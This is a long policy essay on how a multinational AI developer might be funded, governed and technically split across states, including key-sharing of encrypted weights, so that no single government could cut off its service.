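Members can also threaten to leave. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that one member's exit often makes no difference to an organisation's lifespan, while several exits raise the risk of death. When the strongest state in a region leaves, its departure can lead to reform and make survival more likely. ITER fits this pattern, since it survived the American exit of 1998 by designing a cheaper machine. The finding is less reassuring if the reform gives the departing state what it wanted.

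### The American withdrawals and the unpaid bills

In 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the WHO and ordered a review of its membership of every international organisation (Cogan 2025). On 7 January 2026 the White House listed 66 organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, that the country would leave or stop funding. It complained of "little return" on billions of dollars and of bodies that criticise American policy, according to Devex's *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations*.

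The list was long, but the organisations on it received little American funding. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Selective Exit From Global Groups Is Tamer Than Feared* (2026) cites a review by Brett Schaefer of the conservative American Enterprise Institute that put the 66 organisations' share of American contributions to international organisations in 2023 at less than 3%. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, started from the 160 organisations in the government's funding report for that year. The United States has left 22 of them, including the WHO and the cultural agency UNESCO. Those 22 received about $647 million, or 4% of the total, but the share falls below 1% without the WHO and UNESCO. Some of the 66 don't appear in the report because they get their money through a parent organisation.

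The WHO felt its loss much more. In May 2025 its members approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, 21% below the original proposal.

The United States does more financial damage to the UN by staying in and not paying. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) cites Congressional Research Service figures showing that, at the end of September, Washington owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget. Its share of the regular budget is 22%, or about $760 million for 2026, so it was more than a year and a half behind on those payments. The peacekeeping debt would grow even if Washington always paid on time, because the UN charges the United States 26.15% of peacekeeping costs and a 1994 US law caps payment at 25%.

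In August the US administration told Congress that it would pay $725 million, according to a notification seen by Reuters (Dragu 2026, *U.S. Keeps UN Afloat With $725 Million Payment*). That is slightly less than one year's regular dues. A state that pays late can keep its seat, and the organisation has to plan around that state's next decision. China's share exposes the UN further, since China and the US together provide 42% of the regular budget (GZERO Media 2026, *The UN’s “major donor syndrome”*).

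Being useful to the United States does not reliably protect an international organisation's American funding. *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes* (Kenny and Collinson, 2026) found that the commission fighting parasitic sea lampreys in the Great Lakes kept about its usual level of American funding in the 2025 budget year, while many other little-known bodies lost theirs. But *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes limits on funding for two agencies that the State Department had identified as directly advancing national security.

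Dijkstra (2026), in *Second Attempt at America First*, expects many organisations to shrink and some to merge, but thinks they will remain relevant except in the unlikely event that the United States, China and Russia join forces against the whole system. A frontier developer could not shrink in the same way. An aid agency with a fifth less money can still help people, though fewer of them, but a developer with a fifth less computing power may have no competitive model to offer.

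### How far the evidence carries over

Governments create technical bodies where they already want the same thing, which may be why these bodies last. The Universal Postal Union has survived since 1874 partly because every country wants its letters delivered. An organisation's long life may therefore depend more on the problem it handles than on its rules, and the same rules might work less well for a harder problem.

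Few of the organisations in these samples sell anything customers would pay much for. Intelsat did, and its members privatised it once competitors appeared. A valuable product brings in income but also gives members a reason to take the business for themselves. The samples measure survival, activity, reputation or lending, but not how long users would keep access to a service after one state withdrew.

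### What the evidence favours

The evidence is strongest for staff independence in daily practice, because Gray and Lall both linked it to success using different samples and measures, though both results are correlations. A developer's treaty could let its director propose the budget and choose which models to train, but Lall's results suggest that the clause would have little effect unless outside partners had a stake in defending it. Those partners might be hospitals, universities and companies in every member country that used the developer's models.

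Only Gray's study supports putting the headquarters where staff want to live, but the argument is probably stronger for an AI developer than for a trade organisation. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they have other job offers.

Wide membership is strongly correlated with survival, but it is doubtful that membership is the cause, since successful organisations attract members. It would also make a frontier AI developer less secure, because each new government with access to the weights would be another place from which someone could steal them, as Khan stole Urenco's designs.

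The evidence that an independent income protects an organisation from political pressure is indirect. Such income is one of several components of Lall's index, and it helped the Danube commission, but it did not keep politics out of the World Bank's lending. It would still make earmarking and late payment less effective as forms of pressure, because a developer with paying customers could continue for a time without a member's money.

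The case for limiting each member's share of the budget rests on arithmetic and single cases, not on these samples. A member that pays 22% of the budget can leave a 22% gap in it. The case for rules on late payment has similar support, and these rules vary greatly in strictness. Under Intelsat's founding rules, a member lost its rights after three months without a capital payment. Under the UN Charter, a state can lose its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes two full years' dues, and even then a permanent member keeps its veto in the Security Council.

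## Who would pay for a multinational developer, and what would the money buy?

The United Nations' regular budget for 2026, about $3.5 billion, would pay for roughly a month of Anthropic's computing. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Members of a joint developer would have to find far more money than governments usually give an international organisation, and anyone who supplied a large part of it could also stop paying.

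### What the frontier costs in 2026

Anthropic published its accounts in October because it was about to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Its own capital spending for those six months was only $482 million, because it rented most of its computers from firms such as Amazon and Microsoft (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026).

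Renting compute keeps Anthropic's starting cost down but ties it to long contracts. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts the total value of these contracts at about $900 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from October 2026. Tully looked at $630 billion of the contracts and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value, so it pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

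Some of this computing is used to answer customers' questions, and a developer with few customers would not need it. But customers also bring in revenue, which for Anthropic was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about twice its compute costs. A joint developer would start with no customers, and its members would have to cover all its costs until it had some.

### Three estimates for a joint developer

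The lowest of the three best-known estimates comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Its paper *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues) proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. This would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two Blackwell chips, and house them on one to five sites.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives no total cost. It projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the most expensive computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. According to a footnote, these figures cover one run and one cluster, and leading developers may pay for several in a year. The training figures also exclude staff. The paper extrapolates them from one xAI model, assuming that costs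 keep growing at their historical rate, which gives $1.1 billion for 2026. The same footnote mentions that Anthropic's chief executive expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

The table sets the items in Leicht's $500 billion budget beside those of Juijn and colleagues.

| Item | Juijn and colleagues, three years | Leicht, four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, networking and data centres | €24.5 billion | $275–300 billion |
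| Rented computing until those are ready | – | $25 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| Energy and the grid | €1.5 billion | $13 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | – | $25 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents | – | $3 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and regions on side | – | $80 billion |
| Other running costs | €1 billion | – |
| Total | €31.5 billion | $486–511 billion |

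Leicht wants 3 million chips and the Brussels plan has 400,000, which explains most of the difference. He also budgets more per chip because an inexperienced buyer would be entering a crowded market.

The two plans differ even more on pay. Both have around 3,000 staff, but Juijn and colleagues assume an average of €500,000 a year, while Leicht's $40 billion for technical staff works out at about $3.3 million each a year. He argues that the project would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. His numbers are rough, as he says. He sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, about twice what his own pay range of $5–8 million a year implies.

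The $80 billion would go on electricity subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres and "AI dividends" for people who lose out. Leicht calls this "effectively a package of bribes". It is a sixth of his budget, and neither of the other estimates includes a comparable item.

Leicht's estimate is the only one of the three on the scale of current spending. The entire Brussels budget would cover about half of what Anthropic has to pay its suppliers in the next twelve months. Even Leicht's estimate may be too low. He based it in June on one American developer's scheduled build-out, and Anthropic has since disclosed commitments about three times the size of his compute item, though they cover a longer period and are partly for serving customers.

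The two cheaper plans would spend less than the Americans and bet on research methods that American companies neglect. The blueprint points to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came near the frontier for less money. But nobody has yet overtaken the leaders on a much smaller budget, so $125 billion a year, a quarter of Leicht's total, is the safer figure for planning.

### Who gains control, and who can stop paying

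Governments could raise the money in several ways. In the table, "callable capital" means money that members promise to pay only if the organisation cannot meet its debts.

| Source of money | What the payer gains | Who could stop the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payments by member states | Votes, and a say in each budget | Any large member, by paying late or not at all |
| Compute in kind | Physical control of machines on its own soil | The state where the machines are, or the state that supplies the chips |
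| Bonds backed by callable capital | Members set the borrowing limit; bondholders get interest but no votes | Nobody, once the developer has the cash; lenders, or a state that sanctions it, at the next issue |
| Shares | A claim on profits, with or without votes | Nobody, for shares already sold; investors, at the next sale |
| Sovereign wealth funds | The same as other shareholders | The fund's own government, at the next sale |
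| Advance purchase | The service, and influence over what it includes | The buyer, by cancelling |

Yearly payments are the easiest funding to agree on, but also the easiest to withhold. With bonds and shares, a state that turns hostile can block further funding but can't take back money already raised. This protection could matter more than votes in a project that Leicht expects to take two years to produce a frontier model.

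### Splitting $125 billion a year by national income

Suppose the EU, Canada and Australia, the likely core of Leicht's project, split the annual cost in proportion to national income, as CERN's members do. The shares below use rounded 2025 GDP figures.

| Member | Economic output | Yearly payment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $21 trillion | $105 billion | 84% |
| Canada | $2.3 trillion | $11 billion | 9% |
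| Australia | $1.8 trillion | $9 billion | 7% |

Each member would pay about 0.5% of its economic output, which is fair, but if votes were proportional to contributions, the EU would decide everything. Even a rule requiring three-quarters of the votes would not give the others a veto.

A cap on votes would create the opposite problem. Under Intelsat's 40% cap, with the excess split equally between the other two members, the EU would have 40 votes, Canada 31 and Australia 29. Canada and Australia could then outvote the EU while paying only 16% of the bill. They could also do so if each member had one vote, and European taxpayers would be unlikely to accept either arrangement for long.

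The EU is not a single state, so a developer it dominated wouldn't automatically fail the single-state test. But paying through the EU would let individual governments block the money. A payment of $105 billion is about half the EU's annual budget, so it would need new funds, and all 27 governments must agree on the long-term budget. Any one of them could refuse at the start or at each renewal.

If the 27 EU countries joined separately, no member would dominate. Germany would pay the most, about 20% of the bill, which is close to its share at CERN. That is still $25 billion a year, more than Canada and Australia would pay together, and the others could not easily replace it if a new German government pulled out. Leicht would give members shares that they couldn't cash in early, which would discourage leaving, but a government that had decided the project would fail might still leave to save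 the next year's $25 billion.

### Paying in chips

Members could contribute computers instead of cash. The blueprint relies on Europe's public supercomputers and on five planned "AI gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each. Together the five would have at least half a million chips, a sixth of what Leicht asks for. In November 2026 the president of the European Commission spoke of seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua.

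Such machines already have public backing, and a government can more easily justify spending at home. But a country that lends its computers can take them back, and the developer would lose that capacity immediately. Transferring ownership to the developer would strengthen its legal position, but the country would still control the power supply. The blueprint would also let access and licensing rights depend on how much each member contributes, so members would have to agree on what a three-year-old chip is worth.

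### How much callable capital could support

The World Bank's main lending arm has collected only about 7% of its capital in cash. Its members have promised the rest, which the bank has never had to ask for, and those promises help it borrow cheaply. An AI developer could likewise raise several years of funding upfront by borrowing against its members' promises. Under the usual rules of development banks, a member that leaves remains liable for debts from its time as a member.

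Suppose the 27 EU governments, Canada and Australia promised $300 billion between them, in proportion to their economic output, and the developer kept its debts within that sum. If lenders counted every promise in full, it could borrow $300 billion. That would cover 60% of the total cost of Leicht's plan, enough for all its chips and data centres. Cautious lenders would count only promises from the governments with the highest credit ratings, which in 2025 were Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Denmark and Luxembourg. These countries would provide slightly under half of the promises, so the developer could borrow about $140 billion.

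A multinational developer would differ from a development bank in what it bought with borrowed money. The World Bank lends to governments, which repay over decades and whose interest payments cover the interest on the bank's bonds. The developer would spend most of its money on chips. In the Brussels budget, chips and networking take almost three-quarters of the capital cost, and buildings and cooling take the rest. If the chips lasted five years and the buildings twenty, $300 billion of equipment would lose about $48 billion in value every year. Interest at 4% would add $12 billion. After paying for wages and electricity, the developer would need about $60 billion a year to pay off its debts before the equipment became worthless.

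*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of $67 billion. A newcomer would need almost as much, $60 billion a year, to service its debts, and it might have no competitive model to sell for the first two years. If it earned half of that, its members would have to find the other $30 billion each year. Lenders could recover little by selling used chips, especially if the buyers needed American licences.

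Callable capital for an AI developer would therefore be closer to a postponed subscription than to a guarantee that nobody expects to use. Finance ministries would probably see this and count the promise as spending. The project would also call for the money when it was doing badly, which would give a government that wanted to leave its best excuse for refusing to pay. The other members would then have to cover the shortfall, up to the limits of their own promises.

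Borrowing still has a major advantage because a member can't withhold money that is already in the developer's account. The account should not be in dollars at an American bank, because the United States could freeze it. Bonds in euros, sold to European investors, would be safer, but the developer might have to pay a higher interest rate to borrow so much that way.

### Anthropic's shares without power

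Anthropic showed in November 2026 that a company can raise a very large sum and give up very little control. It sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The $81 billion sale was the largest public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). A private sale to seven technology companies raised another $26 billion, and the total was nearly $120 billion including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy.

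A company can raise money without giving investors control by issuing different classes of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes at Anthropic. The public can buy Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the general vote however many exist. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1% and has no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

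The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, holds a single Class T share, which elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, so the founders can choose them alone. Before the sale, investors with preferred shares had one seat of their own, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The founders lose control once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

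Large business partners hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in Class N shares. The buyers in the private sale, who included Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and an arm of TSMC, also got Class N shares.

These companies have a stronger hold on Anthropic through their contracts. *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (Parekh, 2026) lists the commitments in a draft of the filing: $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon, $31 billion to Microsoft and over $160 billion for chips from Broadcom. Google has also agreed to provide up to $10 billion more in financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Zinner notes that the contracts set out what happens if rent goes unpaid, but that nothing shows a supplier has used these rights to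 put pressure on Anthropic. Still, a supplier that stopped delivering would do more damage than one that voted against the founders, and the US government can order most of these suppliers to stop.

A joint developer could copy the share structure, with its member states holding a special share that carries a bare majority of the votes. It could then sell non-voting shares to pension funds and companies, so that no state would gain influence through its investors. Few investors would accept those terms from a newcomer, though. Anthropic's revenue had grown fourteenfold in a year by the time it made its offer. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, propose paying shareholders dividends from commercial models, but acknowledge that this would work only if the developer earns revenue. Leicht expects treasuries to pay most of the costs of the first four years,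 as European governments did with the aircraft maker Airbus, and to sell part of their holding afterwards.

### State investors and advance orders

Some sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's savings, already own parts of frontier developers. Singapore's fund, GIC, took part in Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, a few weeks before the US directive (GIC, 2026). Its shares did not keep Fable 5 running in Singapore, just as Iran's stake in Eurodif did not bring Iran uranium.

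A sovereign wealth fund would be more useful as a founder of a joint developer, because it could invest existing savings without new taxes. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, holds around $2 trillion. But its rules mostly limit it to listed companies, and about half its money is in American assets, which gives Norway a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

Governments could also order the developer's service in advance. In 2009, donors similarly pledged $1.5 billion towards pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, to be paid only as manufacturers delivered them. An AI developer needs the money years before it delivers, so it would have to borrow against the orders, and lenders would charge for the risk that the model turned out to be mediocre. Orders worth $20 billion a year would cover a third of the $60 billion in the borrowing example. Leicht expects member governments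 to be the main early customers anyway, perhaps because American models are not available to them.

An order for the joint model would be a weaker commitment than a subscription if the United States reopened access. A ministry that had promised to buy the model could then get a better American one at a lower price, and if its contract allowed cancellation, it could leave the project cheaply. Buyers would face a risk too. Leicht would let countries outside the core pay for guaranteed access one level below the members', without full votes. If the members later fell out with such a country, it would lose access to the model despite its contract, unless the price had included a copy of the weights.

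## Can the model and its computers be divided so that no one state holds the switch?

A copy of the weights would protect a customer better than a contract, but every government with a usable copy could also leak it, sell it or use it against the others. The developer can instead encrypt the weights, which makes the file useless without a short key. It then leaves an identical encrypted copy in every member state and divides the key so that no one state can open the file alone.

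### Splitting a key among five states

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) showed how to split a key into n shares so that any k of them rebuild it while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The method uses the fact that two points fix a straight line and three points fix a parabola. For k = 3, the developer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the value of the key and gives each state one point on the curve. Any three states can work out the curve and read off the key. Two states learn nothing, because for every possible key there is a parabola through their two points.

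Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is 7 + 3x + 2x². States 1 to 5 receive the values 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. States 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7, and any other three states can use a similar formula. A real key has nearly 80 digits, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every candidate key equally likely to anyone with fewer than three shares. Each share is as long as the secret, so it makes sense to split the key rather than the weights, which can fill a terabyte or more.

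No state can open the file alone if k is at least 2, and no state can stop the others from opening it if k is at most n − 1. Both conditions can hold only with three or more states. With two states, either k = 1 and each can open the file alone, or k = 2 and each can block the other.

If Canada, Germany, Japan, Norway and Switzerland each held one share of the key, with k = 3, any three could open the file but two could not. If Washington persuaded Japan and Norway to refuse, the other three could still open it, but each would then have a veto, so they would need to issue new shares quickly. Shamir notes that a group can do this without changing the key, by drawing a new curve through the same starting value, and that old and new shares can't be combined. Changing the key as well would be safer, because Japan and Norway would need only one more old share to open the old file.

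If a key is split into n shares and any k of them can rebuild it, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block access. With five states holding one share each and k = 2, four would have to refuse, but any two could leak the model. With k = 4, two refusals would lock everybody out. Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1, which gives k = 3 for five states. He also describes giving important people several shares each. A member that paid most of the bill might ask for the same, and with k = 3, three shares would let it open the file alone.

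### A key that the internet already divides

The internet's address system, which turns names into numerical addresses, has used divided control since 2010. The digital signatures that protect it against forged answers all depend on one root key. *Trusted Community Representatives*, a list from IANA, the body that coordinates internet addresses, names seven people who hold shares for recovering the key's backup. Two are American, and the others come from New Zealand, the Czech Republic, Denmark, China, and Trinidad and Tobago. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) sets the threshold at five of seven, so the other five could recover the backup without the Americans if all of them took part. For everyday use of the key, three of seven officers must be present to unlock the signing device.

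According to the practice statement, if 5% of the trusted people were dishonest, the chance of enough of them conspiring would be less than one in a million. That estimate works for people who decide independently, but five governments that depend on the same ally for defence might give way together. The choice of members therefore matters more than the choice of k.

The root key also shows a limit of dividing a key. People from many countries have to take part, but the signing devices are in two secure buildings, one in Virginia and the other in California, and the US government could close both.

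### The machines have to read the weights

A chip can't run a model from an encrypted file, so the weights have to be readable somewhere inside the data centre, and whoever controls the building can try to copy them. Once three of the five states have decrypted the file for a site in Norway, Norway no longer needs the other states' shares of the key. Its police could seize the machines, or the grid operator could cut the power.

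Protected hardware can make copying harder. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's AI chips, encrypt data in use and let outsiders verify which software is running. The members could release the key only to chips verified to be running approved software. But in October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University broke such protections on Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000, and the keys they extracted also undermined Nvidia's. The attack required physical access to the server, which a host government would have. Verification also relies on certificates from the chipmakers, most of them American, so the supplier state would regain some influence. Abecassis and colleagues advise against relying on foreign-owned computers partly because the owner could tamper with the model or cut off access, though they say better hardware security might change that.

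The developer could instead divide the model itself, with each country running some of its layers. No host would then have all the weights, but every request would have to pass through every country, so any one of them could stop the service unless its layers were duplicated elsewhere. It would also be slow, because models write one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each would have to make the whole trip. Five hops of 15 milliseconds would limit an answer to about 13 tokens a second. Cryptographers can also compute directly on shares of a secret without assembling it, but this is far too slow for a frontier model.

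### How many sites, and how much spare capacity?

No code can keep a site's power on, so the developer needs enough spare capacity to withstand losing the site in one country. Suppose it has n sites of equal capacity, each in a different country, and wants to meet all its customers' demand after losing f of them. The remaining n − f sites must carry the whole load, so the developer has to build n/(n − f) times the capacity that demand requires.

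The last column of the table shows how the risk of theft grows with the number of running sites. The figures are based on a purely illustrative assumption that each running site has an independent 2% chance per year of having the weights stolen.

| Sites | Capacity needed to survive losing one | Capacity needed to survive losing two | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 × demand | Impossible | 4% |
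| 3 | 1.50 × demand | 3.00 × demand | 6% |
| 4 | 1.33 × demand | 2.00 × demand | 8% |
| 5 | 1.25 × demand | 1.67 × demand | 10% |
| 10 | 1.11 × demand | 1.25 × demand | 18% |

If customers needed a million chips, five sites would have 250,000 each, or 1.25 million in total. Leicht's budget comes to nearly $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, so the 250,000 spare chips would cost about $24 billion. The developer could normally use them to train its next model. After a cut-off, it could still serve its customers but would lose that training capacity.

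Going from five sites to ten would save only another 14% of demand and nearly double the chance of theft. Khan needed only one careless subcontractor to get Urenco's designs, and a developer with ten sites would have ten sets of guards, technicians and local contractors. Five sites therefore looks about right if the developer wants to survive losing one. Encrypted copies in storage add much less risk, because a thief would also need three shares of the key.

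Sites are rarely equal in size. If one country had 40% of the chips, the developer would need total capacity of 1.67 times demand to keep meeting demand after that country left. The sites may also share a weakness unrelated to location. Nvidia chips in five countries all depend on the same export rules, and a single login system in Frankfurt would let Germany cut off the whole network.

### Training in several countries at once

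Training a model is harder to spread across sites than running it for users, because the chips in a training run must keep exchanging results. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that developers usually concentrate their chips in large data centres to limit this communication overhead.

Consider a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, one full update is two terabytes. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is fast for a connection between countries, would take 160 seconds, while one step of training should take only seconds. The developer could lease far more fibre, as Microsoft did to join AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. Or the sites could exchange updates less often. If each trained its own copy of the model for 500 steps before they averaged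 the results, the delay would shrink to about a third of a second per step, but the copies would drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the computing.

The company Prime Intellect used this second approach in 2024 to train a model on computers on three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the number in the example. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, is easier to divide, because distant sites can do the practice and send back only the results.

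Abecassis and colleagues propose a compromise, with fewer core facilities than member states and other computers helping remotely. They point to work by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each centre trains on its own data without sharing them. Federated learning protects the data, but every centre still receives the model, so it does not keep the weights from the host.

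If five equal sites shared a training run and one dropped out, the others could continue from the last saved version, and the rest of the run would take 25% longer. If the developer relied on one large core site and lost it, the run would stop until the developer could find another. Spreading the work therefore helps with the second half of the single-state test, but only until the chips need replacing.

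The five states could also use the 3-of-5 rule to decide which training runs to start. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of multiparty control as a way to prevent risky training runs. If the hardware could enforce the rule, it would also stop a host from secretly using the developer's chips for its own model.

### Data embassies and escrow

A state can keep legal control over computers it houses in another country. Estonia worries about cyberattacks and invasion, so it keeps copies of its most important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, this "data embassy" is inviolable, as an embassy is, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's permission.

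Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar on a much larger scale. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment in April 2025. The law would let a foreign government run a data centre in the kingdom under that government's own law. Private operators and their customers could also place data there under the law of an approved foreign state.

A data embassy weakens the host's legal power by strengthening the guest's, so it doesn't give a developer independence from every state. An American cloud company that ran a Saudi site under American law would be just as exposed to an order from Washington as it is at home. A joint developer would need its own treaty rules to apply at the site, and the host would still supply the electricity. Estonia's copies are also small enough to move or duplicate cheaply, whereas a site with 250,000 chips would be expensive to move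 or duplicate.

Escrow means leaving something with a third party that must hand it over if a stated event occurs. Companies use it for software they depend on, in case the seller goes bankrupt. An AI developer's customer could ask for the model's weights to be held in escrow and released if, say, a government order stopped the service for more than seven days. The developer would deposit an encrypted file, and the members could each hold a share of the key. The escrow agent then could not leak the model, and could not withhold it if there were other copies.

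The joint developer could offer this to countries outside the core, which would otherwise have only a contract. An American developer probably could not offer it reliably, since its government could block the next deposit or the release of the key. The customer would also need idle chips, trained staff and occasional rehearsals, or it might be unable to run the model in an emergency.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

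Countries can already fall back on the open-weight models that other developers publish for free. The value of this fallback depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a combined index on 3 December 2026. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

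The lag changes with every release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025. From January to May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

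Open models are further behind in cybersecurity, which was the US government's stated concern in June. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for an earlier version of the same model, compared with six to ten months in its previous tests. In April, the US Commerce Department's CAISI reported a general lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That figure is for one model and uses a different set of tests, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the shorter estimates.

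All these comparisons use closed models that the public or the testers could try. The developers may have had stronger ones in private, as Raschka points out, so the true lag may be longer.

The reserve depends on others continuing to publish. The strongest open models are Chinese, and Beijing could stop their release. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for such limits as the models become more dangerous, which would widen the gap. Models that people have already downloaded would stay in use, though some licences forbid military work.

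The joint developer could also publish its model's weights if a state cut it off, so that any customer with enough computers could continue. This would lose sales, risk misuse by criminals, and give the model to the state that had caused the cut-off. Member governments might be unwilling to do it, and a hostile state would probably expect that. It would be easier to publish each model once a freely available model had caught up with it, since little would then remain secret.

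### Why a saved copy is not enough for development

Members with a saved copy of the model and working chips could keep serving customers and adapt the model to new tasks, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch. To build its successor, they would need the training code, the data, the records of failed experiments and the people who understand them. The shared archive should therefore hold everything on that list except the people, as well as the weights. It would not protect members from losing access to newer chips.

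If open models kept lagging by the same amount, one as good as the saved copy would be free to download within three or four months. For cybersecurity it would take a little longer, so a ministry that used its copy to look for flaws in government software would have about half a year before attackers could download a model equally good at finding them.

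## How would the proposed designs stand up to a cut-off?

Most designs for a multinational developer predate the June 2026 directive and were mainly meant to prevent other dangers, such as a reckless race between companies or one country dominating the world with AI. In October 2023, for example, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would have been the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would have stopped everybody else from trying. No government took up the idea, but some later plans keep a ban on outside development. Such a ban makes a cut-off more serious, because if one state stops the shared developer, the members have no alternative.

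### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the study of Intelsat, has since used its lessons to write a detailed design. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets it out with a draft treaty, though he calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have essential parts of the chip industry. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

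The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and other governments and large companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies would have no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

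The American position would be even stronger under the draft treaty, which omits the condition about the founders. Until other governments bought some of the 23%, at most 77% of the shares would carry votes. The United States would have at least 67.5% of those votes, more than the two-thirds needed to take major decisions alone. Its share would fall below two-thirds once other governments had bought slightly more than 1% of all the shares.

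An existing company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would build the models under contract, and the project would own them. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Members would promise not to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model without the project's approval. That is about fifty times the figure Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Countries outside the project that made the same promise would get cheap but restricted access over the internet, and the rest would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

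The United States could stop the service in several ways. MacAskill lists deploying a model as a major decision but does not mention withdrawing one, so the United States could probably withdraw a model with its ordinary majority. It could also send the American contractor a letter, as it did in June 2026.

MacAskill includes two safeguards against a US cut-off. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to open them. If the United States left, the other eight could still open them, and they would have half the computers. But they could keep meeting all the demand only if the project had built twice the capacity it needed, and many of the engineers who knew the system would work for an American company.

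The other safeguard is to give the leaders of all the founding countries access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill wants the switches in case the United States seizes the data centres once they contain AGI. They would let the other founders end the service but not continue it. He sets no minimum number of governments that must agree, so on a literal reading any one of the nine could shut down the data centres.

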